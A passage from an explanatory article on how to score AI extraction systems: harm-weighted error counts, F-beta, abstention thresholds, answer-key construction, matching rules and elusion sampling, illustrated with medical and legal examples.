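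Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a good objection for a public benchmark, but a much weaker one for a hospital choosing a tool for one purpose, since the hospital knows the application and the users and can at least estimate a range for the ratio.

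A harder problem is that a scoring rule can encourage a model to abstain but doesn't give it the ability to identify when it should. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 follow-up, tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

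Smaller models may barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore not proof that a model is following the threshold. Much larger current models may well do better, and a buyer can easily check by changing the threshold in the instructions and seeing whether the output changes.

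Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, to a confidence score attached to each extracted field. This works only if correct fields tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, and how reliably they do varies widely between document extraction studies. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), only 49% of the fields that Claude Sonnet 5 reported from a set of receipts were correct. Its stated confidence was still informative, because a randomly chosen correct field scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time. For one of the two tasks in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the equivalent figure was between 53% and 64%, where chance would give 50%, so a threshold on those scores can do little to separate correct fields from wrong ones.

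A threshold can also perform differently on new documents. In the land-record study, the lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on the validation pages gave 98.7% on the test pages, a small loss. In a more worrying case, Moon calibrated a threshold on confidence scores with one set of trivia questions, and at a target of 75% it did worse on another set than simply telling the model it could abstain.

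Some published gains from confidence scores are inconsistent. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that sending the least confident 20% of extracted fields to human reviewers raised the accuracy of the rest from 73.3% to 99.1%. Even if every field sent to reviewers had been wrong, the accuracy of the remaining 80% could have reached only 91.6%, so the two percentages can't come from the same set of fields.

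### What F-beta weighs

F-beta, the version of F1 with unequal weights, is easiest to understand in counts:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

A missed fact has $\beta^2$ times the weight of a wrong one. In F2, for example, each missed fact weighs as much as four wrong facts. This makes it tempting to set $\beta^2$ equal to the cost ratio and assume that the system with the highest F-beta does the least harm. Rearranging the formula shows why that can fail:

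$$\frac{1}{F_\beta} - 1 = \frac{\beta^2\,FN + FP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}$$

The numerator is total harm, in units of one wrong fact, and the denominator is proportional to the number of correct facts, so F-beta ranks systems by harm per correct fact reported. B's harm is divided over 95 correct facts and A's over only 78. The two systems therefore tie on F-beta at a $\beta^2$ of about 0.81, although their total harm is equal at a cost ratio of 1.06. For any ratio between those values, B has the higher F-beta but does more harm.

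F1 falls in that gap because it sets $\beta^2$ to 1. B has a higher F1 than A (88.4% versus 86.7%), but it makes 25 errors and A makes 24. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, choosing the system with the higher F1 means choosing the slightly more harmful one.

A discrepancy of one error hardly matters, but it can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 wanted facts, and one system reports 50, all correct, while another reports 160, of which 90 are correct. The first makes 50 errors and has an F1 of 66.7%, while the second makes 80 errors and has an F1 of 69.2%. This happens because F-beta counts a missed fact twice, once as an error and once as a correct fact missing from the denominator. Total harm counts it once, with the weight the evaluator has set.

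Tuning a system for F1 can also make it report items that are more likely wrong than right. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve. A system whose best F1 is 88% maximises F1 by reporting every item with a probability above 44%, and one whose best F1 is 50% does so by reporting every item above 25%. If a wrong item and a missed item did equal harm, minimising total harm would give both systems a threshold of 50%. Optimising F1 therefore makes a weak system less cautious than a strong one. A classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything as relevant.

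F1 can still be a sensible summary when nobody knows how the output will be used. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the problem and its aims determine which properties a measure should have. When the aim is to deploy the less harmful of two systems, the evaluator already has the counts needed to calculate harm, and using F-beta instead only makes the comparison less direct.

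### How much output people have to vet

Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, makes a different argument for accepting low precision in tasks that people do easily on a small input but find unmanageable on a large one, such as finding every ambiguous sentence in a huge software specification. Developers of tools for these tasks worry that low precision will give reviewers too many false positives. Berry replies that reviewers care about how much they have to read, which precision alone does not determine.

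The number of correct items in the output equals the size of the output times precision. It also equals the number of relevant items in the input times recall. Setting these equal and dividing by the size of the input gives

$$\frac{\text{Output to vet}}{\text{Input}} = \text{Prevalence} \times \frac{\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}}$$

Prevalence is the share of items in the input that are relevant. If 100 of 1,000 passages are relevant, prevalence is 10%. A high-recall tool, with 100% recall and 50% precision, would return 200 passages, or 20% of the input. A high-precision tool, with 90% recall and 70% precision, would return about 129 passages, or 12.9%. The high-precision tool has the better F1, at 78.8% against 66.7%. Berry would still choose the high-recall tool, because finding the last tenth of the relevant passages seems worth vetting another 7.1% of the input.

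The case for the high-recall tool is stronger than that comparison suggests. Its 71 extra passages include 10 extra relevant ones, so reviewers read about 7 passages for each. To find the same 10 after using the high-precision tool, reviewers would have to read the 871 passages it set aside, about 87 for each.

The rarer the relevant items, the less precision a tool needs. If it has perfect recall and reviewers will accept reading a fifth of the input, the lowest tolerable precision is 50% at a prevalence of 10% and only 5% at a prevalence of 1%. For a patient's record with 200 statements, ten of them relevant, the minimum would be 25%, and the reviewer would read 40 statements. Low precision does eventually become a burden. Berry checks the formula against an older experiment on linking software requirements, in which 41 of 931 possible links were real. A method with 100% recall and 10.1%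 precision left reviewers to vet 43.1% of the possible links.

Berry also uses prevalence to choose $\beta$. At a prevalence of 10%, a person searching by hand examines ten items on average to find one relevant item, so $\beta$ should be about 10. If people can judge an item faster in the tool's output than in the original documents, $\beta$ rises in proportion, so a threefold speed-up makes it 30. At $\beta = 10$, the high-recall tool has an F-beta of 99.0% and the high-precision tool 89.7%, which reverses the F1 ranking.

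The standard formula squares $\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 10 makes each missed item as bad as 100 wrong ones. Berry suspects that this gives recall too much weight and that the formula should use plain $\beta$. Whether a missed item is as bad as 10 wrong ones or 100, the high-recall tool does less total harm, as it does at any ratio above about 6.1.

This estimate accounts for reviewers' time but not for the harm caused by a missed item. It equals one divided by the prevalence, which is the number of statements a reviewer must read, on average, to find a relevant one by hand. Suppose penicillin allergies and home towns each appear in 1% of the statements in a record. The estimate gives a $\beta$ of 100 for both, although missing the allergy could kill the patient and missing the home town would rarely matter. If allergies became ten times as common, the estimated $\beta$ would fall to 10, but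 missing one would be just as dangerous as before.

Berry does limit the argument to critical tasks that nobody can skip and that require recall as close to 100% as possible. If the tool finds less than people can find by hand, they have to do the whole search themselves. In such tasks, the recall requirement already accounts for the harm from missed items, so labour is the main thing left to weigh. A summary of a patient's history is usually different, because nobody will search for the facts it leaves out.

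Language models also weaken the assumption that vetting is quick. The tools in Berry's examples pick items out of the input, so a reviewer can judge each item in its original context. A language model can output an allergy that appears nowhere in the record, and a reviewer has to search the entire record to be certain it isn't there. Links to source passages remove much of that work.

### Where a single ratio fails

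Using the same $w$ and $m$ for every fact assumes that all facts are equally important. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a narrative paragraph with an error that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Importance also depends on the use, since the same date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. The natural fix is to give each type of fact its own weights and add up the harm as before.

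Weights help, but many small successes can still offset a dangerous failure. Suppose that 98 of the 100 wanted facts are routine and two are allergies, and that missing an allergy is ten times as bad as missing a routine fact. System C finds every routine fact but misses both allergies, for a total harm of 20. System D finds both allergies but misses 25 routine facts, for a total harm of 25, so the formula favours C.

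Raising the weight above 12.5 would reverse the result for this pair, but other pairs would have the same problem. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average of two or more qualities with positive weights, a system can have the higher average but do worse on the most important quality.

Differences in importance also complicate review when there isn't time to check everything. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed only 144 to be reviewed. The 144 answers ranked most likely to be wrong included about 43 repairable errors. Ranking answers by a combination of likely wrongness, ease of repair and seriousness raised that to about 102, although both selections contained roughly the same number of wrong answers. But the second selection left more harm unreviewed when errors were weighted by seriousness, because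 easily corrected numbers had displaced worse errors that were harder to fix. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned the seriousness scores themselves, so the experiment shows that finding more repairable errors can conflict with reducing harm, but not how large that conflict would be in a real office.

Some errors, such as a made-up instruction not to resuscitate a patient, are unacceptable however many other facts a system gets right. As long as $w$ is finite, some number of recovered facts will outweigh such an error in the formula. A hospital that would never accept that trade needs a limit on these errors, separate from the total harm. Lonkar therefore recommends setting maximum error rates for critical fields and comparing averages only among systems that meet them. Total harm is still a good way to choose among those systems.

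## Building the answer key and scoring against it

An evaluator counts the wrong and missed facts for the harm formula by comparing a system's output with an answer key. Some decisions about how to build the key and score against it can change precision or recall by tens of percentage points, even when the output stays the same.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) makes most of these decisions explicit. In this benchmark, which the company Contextual AI released in February 2026, models turn 35 PDF documents totaling 2,076 pages into structured records. The documents are loan agreements, company financial filings, research papers, résumés and sports results. A schema for each type of document lists the fields to fill in, and the answer key holds 12,867 values.

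### Choosing the unit

A larger unit contains more details that can be wrong. Suppose a record says that a patient takes 500 mg of metformin twice daily for type 2 diabetes, and a system extracts everything correctly except the frequency, which it gives as "once daily". If the whole sentence is the unit, precision and recall are both 0%. If the drug, dose, frequency and reason are separate units, both are 75%.

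For free text, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information, to evaluate biographies written by language models. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. If every part of a text had to be right to earn any credit, a biography that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right would both score zero.

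Very small units can lose the connections between facts. If the key lists "metformin", "lisinopril", "500 mg" and "10 mg" as four separate facts, a system that swaps the two doses gets a perfect score. The key has to tie each dose to its drug. Small units also give more weight to items with more detail. A drug with a dose, a frequency and a start date counts as four facts and an allergy as one, so omitting the allergy lowers recall less than omitting the drug.

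### Writing the key

Three annotators wrote the answer key for Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark in 67.9 hours. The seven financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, took 56 of those hours. Reviewers checked the annotations, but the benchmark has no figures on agreement between annotators, so we can't tell how often two careful people would have written different keys.

Because this work is so slow, some evaluators let models do part of it. Another benchmark called *ExtractBench*, from the software company LlamaIndex (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), covers 370 documents. For ordinary business documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and provisionally accepted any value on which all the systems agreed, including blanks. A reviewer settled the disagreements by looking at the page. If every system misses a value, however, the key records a blank, and a better system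 that later finds the value loses points. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from different families. They also had people check the scanned forms field by field, and they generated some long lists from known data, so the key for those lists is exact.

The key also has to match the instructions. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to extract the first programme from old newspaper television listings. For one listing, the answer could be "Baywatch Hawaii", the same title with the episode name, or the entire entry with its caption codes. The team kept a separate key for each version of the instructions.

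When two annotators write keys independently, the evaluator can accept everything that either found (the union) or only what both found (the intersection). The intersection is shorter, so a system has fewer facts to miss, but more of its output matches nothing in the key. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues and citations from court judgments, the choice barely affected precision. Precision for citations was 74.3% with the union and 73.0% with the intersection, and precision for issues was 94.9% with either. Precision would change more if annotators often disagreed about facts the system had reported.

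### Matching output to the key

Ferguson and colleagues attach a matching rule to each field in the schema. An identifier must match exactly, an amount can differ by a small margin such as 0.1%, and a language model judges whether company names such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" refer to the same company.

Scoring every field by the same rule would cause mistakes. One common fuzzy rule counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character out of five, which gives a similarity of 0.8. Ferguson and colleagues use 0.8 as the pass mark for fuzzy text fields, so applying that rule to doses could accept a tenfold overdose. Exact matching would catch the overdose but also reject "5mg" because of the missing space.

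When a scorer rejects a correct value because of its wording, the value counts as both a wrong fact and a missed one. If this happened to one of the seven correct facts in the 10-fact record, precision would fall from 87.5% to 75% and recall from 70% to 60%. The effect on real tests can be much larger. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports an average F1 on open-ended extraction of 20.7% under strict matching, 42.7% under medium matching and 71.3% under lenient matching.

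A lenient score may be no more accurate than a strict one. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), a study of extracting product attributes, found that only 23.2% of exact-match failures were correct in meaning. It also warns that fuzzy matching can accept partial matches with the wrong meaning. The safest check is probably to read a sample of the answers that the lenient rule accepted and the strict rule rejected.

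Evaluators also differ on whether to count a misread value as a missed fact as well as a wrong one. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, counts it only as a false positive, which raises recall.

To score a list, the scorer must first work out which items in the output correspond to which items in the key. Suppose the key lists five drugs and the system leaves out the first but gets the other four right. Comparing the lists by position would pair every drug in the output with the wrong one, so precision and recall would both be 0%. Ferguson and colleagues instead ask a language model to sort the items into matched pairs, missed items and spurious items, and then compare the fields within each matched pair. This gives four matches, one miss and no spurious items, so precision is 100% and recall is 80%.

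Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the pairing with the fewest mismatched values. The algorithm always gives the same score for the same output. A language model may not, but it can recognise that "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug.

### Blank fields

For single fields, Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three states: present, null (the field is explicitly empty) and missing (the field does not appear in the output at all). If the key has a value and the output lacks the field, the error is an omission. If the key has null and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues record the same situations very differently:

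| Key | Output | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | Field missing | Omission | Lowers precision and recall |
| Null | 5 mg | Hallucination | Lowers precision and recall |
| 5 mg | 50 mg | Wrong value | Lowers precision and recall |
| Null | Null | No error | Raises precision and recall |

Under the rules in the last column, precision and recall are always equal for single fields and can differ only for lists. If the 10-fact record were a form with ten fields, its two omissions and one misread dose would make both measures 70%, although its precision by the usual formula is 87.5%. A buyer who reads precision on this benchmark as the share of reported values that are right could therefore be badly misled by results on forms.

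Giving credit for correct blanks also raises scores on sparse forms. If only 20 of a form's 100 fields are filled in, a system that returns null for every field gets 80% precision and 80% recall under these rules, but 0% recall on the filled fields. Zhang and colleagues sensibly give the credit so that a system doesn't lose points for correctly leaving a field blank. An evaluator can keep the credit and also report recall on filled fields alone.

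Scoring can also favour guessing over leaving a blank. In the television-listings test, models were told to return null for illegible text and never to guess. GPT-5 followed these instructions on small, blurry print and scored 0%, while models that guessed got partial credit for any characters that overlapped with the right answer. Kalai and colleagues criticised scoring that gives wrong answers and blanks the same score, but this test created an even stronger incentive to guess because a made-up title scored higher than a blank.

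*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), which tests extraction from farming research, measures the errors separately. One measure, the "factual rate", is the share of fields filled in the output that are also filled in the key. The name is a little misleading, because the misread dose in the 10-fact record would leave the factual rate at 100%. The error would appear only in a separate similarity score for fields filled in both the output and the key.

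Scoring requires deciding what counts as a blank, because models may write "n/a", return an empty string or explain in a sentence that the text does not contain the figure. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), which extracts figures from company sustainability reports, counts all of these as null, along with software error messages. It found that such decisions changed which system configuration it would recommend. In *HUGO-CS*, the model often filled optional fields with summaries of information recorded elsewhere, while human labellers left them empty. Those entries reduced agreement with the key even when they contained nothing false.

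### Choosing the denominators

Sometimes a system returns nothing that a scorer can use. Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on all 35 documents, and 103 of the 210 attempts were invalid. Some outputs were empty or cut off, 31 had a stray comma that stopped a standard program from reading them, and 20 attempts failed because the document exceeded a page limit. The researchers counted every field in an invalid attempt as failed and kept it in the denominator.

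This decision had a huge effect on the pass rate, the share of fields whose content matched the key well enough. So did the method of averaging. All four figures below come from the same 210 attempts, and the second is a recalculation from the published counts:

| What the scorer averages | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All fields pooled | 4.6% |
| Each document given equal weight | 25.1% |
| All fields except those in financial filings | 28.0% |
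| Fields in valid outputs only | 72.9% |

The pooled rate is so low because the financial filings supply 84% of the fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. Zhang and colleagues give each document equal weight, so long forms do not dominate, and score a failed document as zero. The 72.9% is too flattering as an estimate of overall performance, since models produced valid output mostly on the easier documents. (The models date from late 2025, so these figures are more useful for understanding scoring than for judging current systems.)

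Valid output can still score badly. For sports results, 27 of the 30 outputs (90%) were valid, but only 45 of 360 fields (12.5%) passed. The three invalid outputs explain very little of this, because only 13.9% of fields passed in the other 27. The main cause was that the pass rate counts the 12 fields in the schema, not the individual values beneath them, and one field can hold a whole nested list of athletes. Ferguson and colleagues report that differences in the structure of these lists made fields fail even when the individual values were largely correct. A model that copied every name and time correctly but grouped the athletes wrongly could fail the entire list. That may be fair if a program loads the list straight into a database, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can read individual values such as times.

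Leaving unanswered items out of the denominator rewards a system for not answering. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found this fault in the official scorer for ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents. The scorer penalised wrong answers but left missing ones out of the average, so a system with seven right answers and three wrong ones could raise its score from 70% to 100% by not submitting the wrong ones.

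*ElectroChemLLM* (2026), which extracts data from electrochemistry papers, calculates its scores in two ways. In the main evaluation, properties that the system failed to extract count against recall. A second evaluation covers only the combinations of paper and property for which the system reported something. A developer can use the second to judge how well the system reads values once it has found them, but a buyer can't use it to judge completeness, because it leaves out properties that the system skipped entirely.

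The share of errors that are omissions can also mislead, because it depends on how many other errors a system makes. In one test from *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system for extracting data from scientific articles, omissions made up 92.1% of the system's 1,721 errors and 75.5% of the 2,697 errors from a simpler prompting method. ArticleMiner therefore made fewer omissions than the simpler method, about 1,585 against 2,036, even though they were a larger share of its errors.

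### What an incomplete key does to the scores

Scoring assumes that the answer key is right. Fox and colleagues tested that assumption on PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, two public collections of simulated medical consultations in which the usual answer key is a clinician's note. They used a language model to compare 98 of these notes with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how someone understands or manages the patient's condition. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

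More than half of the material discrepancies in each collection were missing facts. The rest were errors, unsupported statements and cases of "hardened uncertainty", such as a note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

The averages are more informative than the 100%, because a strict auditor will find something wrong with almost any note. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a single model did the auditing and that PriMock57's notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. But even if the audit overcounted material discrepancies fivefold, each note would still contain one or two.

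A fact that is missing from the key distorts the scores in one of two ways. If the system reports the fact, the scorer finds no match and counts a correct extraction as a wrong fact. If the system also leaves it out, the scorer has no way to notice the omission. Suppose the key for the 10-fact record lacks one fact that the system reported correctly and one that it omitted:

| Key | Facts in key | Facts reported | Matches | Precision | Recall |
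|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Two facts missing | 8 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 75% |

The incomplete key makes the system look less accurate and more complete than it is. A perfect system that reported all ten facts would score only 80% on precision, while a system that missed the same two facts as the annotator would score 100% on both measures.

If the answer key contains a wrong dose, a system that reports the right one is marked as having one wrong fact and one missed fact. If the key contains an invented symptom, a system that correctly leaves it out is marked as having missed a fact.

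Scorers can reject many correct extractions. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested systems that identify the limitations of scientific papers, and examined 100 outputs that had matched nothing in the key. It judged 67 of them valid, because the key either lacked the point or recorded it at a different level of detail, and only 13 plainly incorrect. Limitations are more open to interpretation than doses or dates, and the paper was judging its own system, so an evaluator would probably find a rate well below 67% for simple fields.

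Reviewing a system's apparent errors is a common way to correct an answer key. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), experts confirmed that some apparent errors were real diagnoses or events that the human annotators had missed. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a larger review of disagreements between a model judge and clinicians' labels on medical notes. It covered 150 disagreements about hallucinations and 280 about omissions, and 19 items remained too unclear to use.

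This kind of repair only finds facts that the annotator missed and the system reported. Facts that both missed stay out of the key, so the repair corrects precision but leaves measured recall too high. Having a second person or a different model look for candidate facts helps. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of labelling factual errors in medical text, found that first-pass annotators missed errors that later adjudicators confirmed. Having a model suggest further candidates improved coverage but could not replace the human annotators.

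Fox and colleagues rebuilt their key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note and had to support every required fact with a quotation. The team then ran three further model checks for unsupported or trivial items, important omissions and information from outside the transcript. On 27 consultations the team had written, the method recovered 646 of the 650 facts in the human-written lists. It also found 13 facts that belonged in the note but were missing from those lists.

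The new lists averaged 42.4 required facts per consultation, compared with 24.1 in the human-written ones. A note containing exactly the facts on an average human-written list would have a recall of 100% against that list but only about 57% against the new one. Fox and colleagues narrowed the gap by keeping only facts whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient. Choosing the facts for an answer key is therefore partly a judgement about their importance, even when everyone agrees on what the document contains.

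### Why early factuality scores left out recall

FActScore measures only precision, the share of the atomic facts in a model's answer that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. A checker can look up each fact without deciding what else the answer should have included. Measuring recall would require a list of everything that belongs in a good biography, and Min and colleagues left that for future work. Their example of an accurate but incomplete answer is a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

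FActScore also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest. If each refusal had counted as zero, the score would have been 50.0%. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score, so that readers can at least see when a model reached high precision by writing very little. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the original assumption that every fact is equally important.

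One early attempt to add recall, which *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes, used a target number of facts. If $S$ is the number of supported facts in an answer and $K$ is the target, then

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

With a target of ten, any ten true statements give a recall of 100%, however trivial they are. The score also doesn't show which facts are missing.

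### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the target number with an actual list. Their method retrieves documents relevant to a question, has a language model break them into atomic facts and removes duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic ($s$). After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of fact $k$ is

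$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha \cdot \frac{r_k-1}{4} + \beta \cdot \frac{s_k-1}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each rating counts. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list:

$$\text{Weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}_k \cdot \text{covered}_k}{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}$$

Here $\text{covered}_k$ is 1 if the answer states or implies the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

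Suppose two facts in the 10-fact record are allergies rated 5 on both scales, and the other eight are rated 3 on both. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, each allergy has a weight of 2 and each ordinary fact a weight of 1, for a total of 12. Two systems that each miss three facts have the same unweighted recall, 70%. If one misses three ordinary facts, its weighted recall is 9/12, or 75%. If the other misses both allergies and one ordinary fact, its weighted recall is 7/12, or 58%.

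These weights measure how important a fact is to an answer, not how much harm missing it would do. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, a fact rated 1 on both scales has zero weight, and no fact can weigh more than eight times as much as any other fact with nonzero weight. A hospital that considers a missed allergy 50 times as bad as a missed appointment date would have to use its own weights, which it could do easily because the formula works with any set of weights.

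Incomplete keys are a problem for this method too. On biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study, Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, whereas the older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% when people checked its claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be that much worse. More likely, the retrieved documents covered too little, since far more claims lacked support than contradicted the evidence.

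Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for all six models on two of the three question sets, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision.

Someone still has to assign the importance ratings, and models disagree about them. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one model family grade 171 details from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models agreed on 66% of them, which sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

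$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.177, which implies that the two models would have agreed on about 59% of the details by chance alone. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric. A detail is critical if getting it wrong would plausibly change what the next clinician does or create a safety risk. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one. With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. This is not directly comparable with the earlier result, because both the models and the details had changed. On a design closer to the original, kappa with the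 rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement but not all.

Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades are right, but a check by two clinicians was encouraging. The clinicians' grades matched the rubric-based ones on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away. The rubric also led one model family to grade more details as critical, 64% instead of 51% of the same 472. This kind of change alters weighted recall even if the system's output stays the same, so two weighted scores are comparable only if the graders used the same rubric.

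## Finding missed facts without an answer key

Once a system is in use, nobody has an answer key for the documents it processes. An auditor can still estimate precision with little work, because every wrong fact is in the output. If a pharmacist checks 200 reported facts against their sources and finds 170 right, precision is probably between 79% and 89%. Missed facts are harder to find because they are in the text that the system left out, which is usually far longer than the output and mostly irrelevant. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *OmitEHR* when they tested a tool that looks for omissions in hospital summaries. Their clinicians judged the ten sentences per hospital stay that the tool ranked highest. Measuring recall would have meant reading about 580 sentences per stay, which the researchers did not have the resources to do.

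### Sampling what the system set aside

Lawyers who search large document collections usually read a random sample of the documents the software rejected as irrelevant. The share of that sample that turns out to be relevant is an estimate of elusion, a term Roitblat introduced.

Suppose a system goes through 100,000 documents, selects 10,000 at 85% precision and sets aside the other 90,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the 90,000 and find 15 relevant ones. Elusion is then about 1%, so the system missed about 900 relevant documents:

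$$\text{Recall} \approx \frac{8{,}500}{8{,}500 + 0.01 \times 90{,}000} = 90.4\%$$

The estimate rests on only 15 missed documents, so it is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.6% to 1.6%, which puts recall between 85% and 94%. The reviewers read 1,500 documents to get an interval nearly as wide as the one the pharmacist got from 200 facts.

An evaluator can use the same method on patient records by splitting them into sentences and sampling the ones from which the system extracted nothing. A sentence that repeats a fact the system has already reported shouldn't count as a miss.

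### Why low elusion can hide poor recall

An elusion rate of 1% sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with almost any level of recall. Each of these systems searched 100,000 documents:

| Relevant documents found | Documents set aside | Elusion | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 90% |
| 850 | 99,000 | 1% | 990 | 46% |
| 0 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0% |

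The last system selected no documents, and its elusion is low only because few documents in the collection were relevant. A buyer therefore learns very little from an elusion rate without also knowing how many relevant documents the system found.

If reviewers read 1,500 discarded documents and find none relevant, elusion could still be as high as 0.2%. At that rate, a system that found 100 relevant documents in a collection of 100,000 would have missed about 200, for a recall of only 33%. To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read more than 20,000 discarded documents and find none relevant.

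Facts such as drug allergies are dangerous to miss, and because they are rare, an evaluator has to read many sentences to find the missed ones. The evaluator can read less by sampling more heavily from sentences that contain words like "allergy" or "reaction", then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The evaluator still needs to sample some of the other sentences, because a note might record an allergy only by saying that penicillin gave the patient a rash.

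### Sampling the documents that people reviewed

The elusion formula also assumes that reviewers made no mistakes on the documents outside the discard pile. In a typical legal review, software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones and mark each relevant or irrelevant, and the unread rest form the discard pile. An elusion sample covers only the discard pile, so it can't detect relevant documents that a reviewer marked irrelevant.

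ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with 5 million documents, where a second check samples all three piles:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

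With the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, which together make a stratified sample, it is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the drop comes from the middle pile, since correcting only the first pile would lower recall to 74%.

The article's author works for a litigation services company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but similar gaps occur in practice. The article cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of the entire collection without knowing how the first review had treated each document, and this sample gave a recall of 64%.

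The most detailed comparison comes from a lawsuit over a defunct Irish insurance company. According to eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024), Maura Grossman, Gordon Cormack and three professionals from Grant Thornton Ireland tested two document-review tools on the same collection. One was Grossman and Cormack's own and the other was a leading commercial product. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper by the same five people, list the commercial product's recall under both kinds of check. The stratified check also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabelled or that only the other tool had found. The team ran each elusion test twice, once with the original reviewers and once with different ones. Six categories of document had results for every method:

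| Category | Stratified | Elusion, original reviewers | Elusion, different reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

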